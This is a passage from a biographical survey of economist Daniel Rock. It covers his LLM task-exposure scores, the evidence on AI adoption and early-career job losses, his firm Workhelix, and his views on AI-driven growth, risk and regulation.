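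Rock thinks the scores have predicted well where people would take up LLMs. He pointed to the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the company's model Claude by O*NET task and shows use roughly where the scores predicted it. Management was an exception. Benzell suggested this was because many people use Claude for hobbies, and people don't manage as a hobby.

In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used such records to create a measure called "observed exposure". According to Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), it combines what LLMs could do with what people use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated and work-related use. Actual use was far below what was feasible. *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement* reports that 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs were feasible for LLMs, but only 33%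 showed up in use.

Massenkoff and McCrory built Rock's scores into their measure, so this is not an independent test of those scores. A task counts as zero if its β is below 0.5, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the general point that a measure built partly from theoretical exposure cannot be separate evidence of adoption.

Bick and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they asked workers directly. In four waves of a national online survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important activities of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of workers using AI and the GPT-4 version of Rock's scores was 0.21 for α, 0.63 for β and 0.70 for ζ. The correlation was only 0.08 for the 2018 machine-learning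 scores. An alternative measure by Felten and co-authors, which compares AI's capabilities with the abilities each job requires, had a slightly higher correlation than ζ, at 0.73.

α did badly even though it covers the tasks for which an LLM needs no additional software. One likely reason is that the E1 ratings were unreliable. Another is that workers in 2025 and 2026 had tools that raters in 2023 could only imagine, so the distinction between E1 and E2 no longer matched what a chatbot could do.

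Even ζ accounts for only about half the variation in AI use between occupations. Some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual use were for receptionists (54% predicted, 7.6% actual) and chief executives (52% predicted, 79.7% actual). Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less because they face rules on confidential data and have less freedom to experiment. Much of the variation is also between people doing the same job. Occupation explained less than a fifth of the differences in which workers used AI, and no task had an adoption rate above 70%.

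The survey also casts doubt on measures built from chat records. A classifier has the text of the conversation but usually not the user's job, so it tends to assign chats to generic tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset were classified as editing written material, a task that O*NET lists for occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. Most people edit as part of another task, such as writing a report or a legal brief.

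### Have exposed jobs declined?

The evidence on whether people have lost jobs to AI is much less settled than the evidence that people use it in exposed jobs. According to TechInformed, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they did find a tentative sign that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 had slowed.

The largest study of workers aged 22 to 25 is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Rock's former adviser Brynjolfsson with Chandar and Chen. It used records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from the payroll company ADP and sorted occupations into fifths by Rock's β. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers in this age group fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had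 grown at the same rate as in the other jobs. Employers hired fewer young workers in the exposed jobs but did not let more go. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, combined the same exposure scores with monthly unemployment insurance claims. They found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause, and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The risk closely followed interest rates, and once the analysis controlled for them, exposure had no significant additional effect after November 2022. LinkedIn profiles also showed that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a gap that opened before ChatGPT's release.

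The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Unemployment claims mostly miss graduates who have never held a job, the group in which the payroll data show harm, and the LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024. The payroll gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Interest rates could have caused an early downturn, and AI could have affected hiring later. But Frank and colleagues' result means that ChatGPT's release can't be treated as a clean dividing line between a labour market without AI and one with it.

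Education is a more serious problem for the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 17.9 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9.1 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or LLMs may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates offer, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Because Rock's scores rise with education, these explanations are hard to distinguish using occupation data alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates.

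Their most suggestive finding is that young workers' employment fell in jobs where people mostly have Claude do a task for them, but showed no similar decline in jobs where people mostly work on the task with Claude. They used Anthropic's records to separate the two kinds of jobs. Rock says an exposure score cannot capture this distinction. The finding depends, however, on sorting chats into occupational tasks, which Bick and colleagues found unreliable.

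## Workhelix, transformative AI and public views, 2023–2026

Rock's exposure scores rate every accountant in the country the same, so they give a manager little help in deciding where to begin with AI. Workhelix, a company he founded with Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and James Milin, sells a version of the analysis tailored to individual employers. McAfee is a principal research scientist at MIT Sloan (Lindsey, 2026, *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee*). The company launched publicly in April 2024 and raised $15 million in 2025. Some profiles call Rock its director of research, but he was chief technology officer by 2025, when the software author Gene Kim introduced him as such at a conference in Las Vegas. The speakers' bureau Stern Strategy Group also gives him that title.

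O*NET lists about 20,000 tasks for the whole American economy. Workhelix draws up a separate list for each client, which Rock put at around 10,000 tasks in his Las Vegas talk, *Building AI Value from an Economist's Perspective* (2025). The company estimates how much AI could speed up each employee's work, then compares this with how many days the employee used the client's internal language model. Employees who have a lot to gain but rarely use AI are the place to start, and Rock advises having the heavy users teach them. At one client, the sales staff had the most to gain from AI. Managers said their salespeople didn't really use it, but Workhelix found a few who did, and they were far ahead of their colleagues.

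Workhelix sells a product built on a method close to Rock's research. It breaks jobs into tasks in the same way, and Rock uses the J-curve to explain to clients why returns arrive late. He therefore has a financial interest in the idea that companies need careful measurement and reorganisation to profit from AI.

At one client, software developers who used AI made 44.2% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than those who didn't. But the better developers had adopted AI first. After correcting for that, Rock estimated the effect of AI itself at about 11.2%, so roughly three quarters of the apparent benefit came from differences between the developers. He did not explain how he made the correction or give a margin of error, and the developers were using an older version of the tools. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

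Rock thinks returns on AI have been disappointing because most firms add it to each step of their existing process. In a hypothetical example, revenue rises at once if salespeople become 25% more productive, but if a researcher 60 or 70 steps earlier becomes 50% or 100% more productive, the later steps limit the gain, which may be only 0.2% by the end. Executives then see no return and are tempted to cut staff. Rock thinks they should keep their employees, who know the business well, and shorten the path from their work to the final product.

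Rock was also involved in the Wharton–Gates build-a-thon of May 2026, a one-day event for about 30 people in five teams.

### What firms would be for

Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, made Rock an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in 2023, according to its *Community Perspective*. It also supported his more speculative work on what companies would look like if expert-level AI were available in every field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls such AI a "datacenter full of geniuses". In the chapter *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) assume it is about to arrive and set aside how likely that is. Eduard Talamàs is an economist at IESE Business School in Spain. Aaron Chatterji, on leave from Duke University, was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared, though it includes a statement that OpenAI did not support the work.

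They begin with the usual production function and add intelligence, I, as a new input:

Y = A(I)·F(K, L, I)

Intelligence appears twice because it can do work, as labour does, and can also produce ideas that raise total factor productivity, A. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. If anyone can copy a genius at almost no cost, one more copy adds almost nothing to output, so the price of intelligence falls towards zero. Wages for knowledge work that AI can do also fall. Income goes to whatever remains scarce, which might include workers who know how a particular firm operates and can give AI the context it lacks.

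Cheap intelligence could also make ideas plentiful and hard to profit from. A company's rivals would have the same AI and might use it to work out the company's secrets. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this could change the boundaries of firms. Companies now keep some work in-house partly to protect what they know, and they would have more reason to contract it out if their secrets leaked anyway.

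Another reason for firms to exist is that experts have limited time. In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers handle the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, so experts see only the hard cases. Enrique Ide and Talamàs added AI to this model and found that AI that completes projects by itself raises total output more than AI that can only help others solve problems. But it also widens the gap in labour income because it favours the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only help benefits less knowledgeable workers.

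Companies also turn private skill into something others can use. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita couldn't get a home bread machine to knead dough properly, and X-rays of the loaves didn't help. The software developer Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to a hotel baker, learned how he stretched and twisted the dough, and spent a year with the engineers building the motion into the machine. An AI's skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they can be transferred to another machine by copying the file. That may make it pointless to put know-how into words, or it may make doing so more valuable, if people need to understand what the machines have learned in order to work with them.

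The chapter mostly lays out opposing possibilities for company size and competition. A single founder using many AI agents might run a very valuable company, but competitors could copy what that founder built. Start-ups have no old routines to change, while large companies may have better access to computing power and to the suppliers of AI models. If only a few firms control those models, their customers will pay more for them. Meanwhile, AI shopping agents that constantly search for bargains could push prices down, squeezing the companies between the model suppliers and shoppers.

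Chatterji and colleagues want researchers to measure how quickly AI creates new tasks for people, what slows investment in it, which inputs become scarce and how long an AI takes to uncover a competitor's valuable ideas. They also question the standard assumption that firms can adjust their workforce cheaply but build up knowledge only slowly, since AI may turn some of employees' knowledge into software that firms can buy. These points apply only if AI falls short of an all-knowing planner, because such a planner might make firms unnecessary.

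The chapter contains no estimates, and when a development could either help or hurt large companies, it gives no way to tell which effect would be bigger. It is useful because it shows which facts would settle the matter. It also complicates Rock's own expectation of slow change. Firms usually need many years to build intangible capital, but Chatterji and colleagues note that AI agents might build some of it themselves, which would shorten the delay.

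### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Rock has held much the same view of jobs since at least 2023, when he told Schmidt Sciences that he was trying to think about them in new ways. He thinks "Will robots take all our jobs?" is the wrong question, because AI will affect some tasks within a job more than others. In June 2024, he said AI was more likely to speed up tasks than to replace whole jobs, Gannatti (2024) reported in *Behind the Markets*.

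When Rock was a graduate student, the economist Joseph Stiglitz asked him over lunch why tasks come in bundles. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin in 2025 that he still had no great answer beyond the cost of coordinating people. He expected AI to change which tasks make up a job and to give some jobs new names. He also expected people to spend more of their time on whatever AI helped with least. His example of a new bundle was the "forward-deployed engineer", who needs to be good at both software and dealing with customers, and Workhelix had just hired one.

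By April 2026 he had become less sure of the details. In Feedforward's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a podcast from a business network that uses Rock as an expert, he said that jobs would continue to exist. But when he revisited his examples of tasks that AI might not help with, he found that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were starting to help with them. A year earlier, the programmer Steve Yegge had told him that fleets of agents were coming. Rock had thought that nobody worked that way, but the fleets arrived within six to eight months.

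He also pointed to a weakness in his exposure scores, which add up a job's tasks as if all were equally important. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead treat the tasks as dependent on one another, like the parts of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed because one seal, an O-ring, failed. If AI speeds up nine of a job's ten tasks, the worker may still produce little more because the tenth limits output, and skill at that task becomes more valuable. On this account, a high exposure score can go with higher pay, and researchers cannot predict what will happen to a job without knowing which tasks are bottlenecks.

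The podcast's host, Adam Davidson, raised the darker possibility that few people can do anything valuable enough to be worth employing. Rock disagreed, arguing mainly that human wants are unlimited and there is always something to improve. That implies there will be more work to do, but not that people will do it. If AI can do the additional work more cheaply too, the extra demand will go to more AI. *Transformative AI and Firms* allows for this, saying that machines could replace people in much of today's knowledge work.

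Rock was more worried about who would benefit. If machine intelligence became radically cheap within three or four years, he said, a small group of people and machines could pull far ahead of everyone else, and prosperity would not be widely shared. He said people would need to become experts much faster than schools now allow, but admitted he had no concrete plan for achieving this. He also didn't think people who find their satisfaction outside work should be heavily penalized for it.

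### How fast the economy could grow

Rock is optimistic about growth because the work most exposed to language models includes science, engineering and teaching, which build up the knowledge and skills that other industries use. He told Benzell and Fradkin that this could greatly speed up growth, at least temporarily. He said computer scientists tend to find him too pessimistic about what the models will eventually do, while economists usually find him too optimistic.

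Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Rock discussed growth on the Faster, Please! podcast on 28 April 2026. The programme notes for the episode, *The future of work in an age of AI* (2026), contrasted its "more realistic outlook" with both warnings that white-collar jobs will soon disappear and predictions of modest gains.

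Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia at Anthropic, argues that change could come much faster. He warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, because AI would then improve itself without waiting for human researchers, as Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

In July 2026 Korinek, Brynjolfsson and two others organised a public statement on the subject. It warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a far shorter time, possibly with large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, according to Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026). In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to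 AI. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed at first. Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

*Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn* (Ethier, 2026) lists Andrey Fradkin and Rock's co-author Prasanna Tambe among the first signatories. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, was another. People who disagree that much could all sign because the statement forecasts only what AI may do, and it calls for action on guardrails and institutions without prescribing a particular policy. The signatures are good evidence that economists think a fast transformation is worth preparing for, but they don't make any particular growth rate more likely.

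Rock expects a slower pace because firms have to reorganise before better models help them much. He said on Feedforward that about 10% of users account for roughly half of all AI use at every company he has looked at. He doesn't expect this to last, since colleagues should eventually copy what works. Programmers took up fleets of agents quickly, which is evidence against his view, although they can change their tools more easily than a bank or hospital can change its procedures. A timescale of decades looks too long if AI agents can do much of the reorganising.

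Peter McCrory, now Anthropic's chief economist, combines the two views. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) reports on McCrory's September 2026 discussion with the Harvard economist Jason Furman. McCrory said that the range of tasks models can complete alone was doubling every four to seven months, but that companies first had to pay for costly reorganisation, as the J-curve predicts. From existing use of Anthropic's models, he estimated that AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. Furman replied that the parts of the economy AI can't automate might limit the total gain. McCrory saw no mass unemployment, but in his most extreme scenario workers' share of national income fell from 60% to about 45%, which gives a rough measure of Rock's concern about shared prosperity. The 1.8-point estimate comes from a company that sells AI, and it assumes that the time savings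 of today's users will spread through the whole economy.

### Risk and regulation

Rock gave his fullest account of the dangers of AI to Benzell and Fradkin in 2025. He was most afraid that someone might use a powerful model to manufacture a virus, because COVID-19 had just shown how much damage one virus can do. More broadly, he worried about technology that makes individuals more powerful, including those who want to do harm. Governments might respond by expanding surveillance and control, and people would lose some of their freedom.

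Benzell thought other dangers were nearer. Building a laboratory to make a disease takes many steps, whereas armies already use AI to select targets, and a small armed drone could wait in a city for a particular person to leave a building. Rock was less afraid of the weapons themselves, since people also kill without AI, but he feared that rival countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, each building them because the others might. Fradkin pointed out that AI also makes attackers easier to trace. AI may favour attack for some threats and defence for others, so better tracing of drones is little reason to worry less about viruses.

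Even so, Rock did not favour strict regulation of AI models. He preferred to find out what they were good for, and he saw biased or offensive output as a minor setback along the way. He opposed a six-month pause in development, an idea that an open letter had made famous in March 2023. He also disliked rules requiring developers to register with the government or report to it, calling them "terrible for startups". Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, so strict rules can leave the market to a few large companies. He thought European privacy law had shown this trade-off and that politicians were unwilling to acknowledge it. He introduced the argument by saying he would "shop my book", a trader's phrase for promoting one's own investments. He would accept whatever elected officials chose, provided they took the loss of competition into account.

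The argument works best against rules that apply to every company. Lawmakers can limit reporting duties to developers above a certain revenue or amount of computing power, which would spare most start-ups and still cover the companies with the most capable models. Rock's own fear of engineered viruses is a reason to want such reports, because a government can't prepare for a dangerous capability it doesn't know about. A pandemic is also one of the clearest cases of harm to others, which is the usual economic reason to regulate.

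The argument for a pause is that safety research and public institutions might catch up while development stopped. Rock said in 2025 that he was not yet worried. Korinek responds to that attitude in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". But the statement Korinek helped organise calls for guardrails and new institutions, not a pause, and a pause would also delay the benefits that Rock expects. The safety gained from a six-month pause would depend on what researchers could do in that time.

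On Feedforward in April 2026, Rock said that AI had become a political issue sooner than he expected. He thought this was dangerous because he would rather let people and companies learn to work with AI. He also said that if AI advances too quickly, the people building it might stop trying to improve the existing economy and instead create a separate one that only trades with it, which "could get dystopian kind of quickly".
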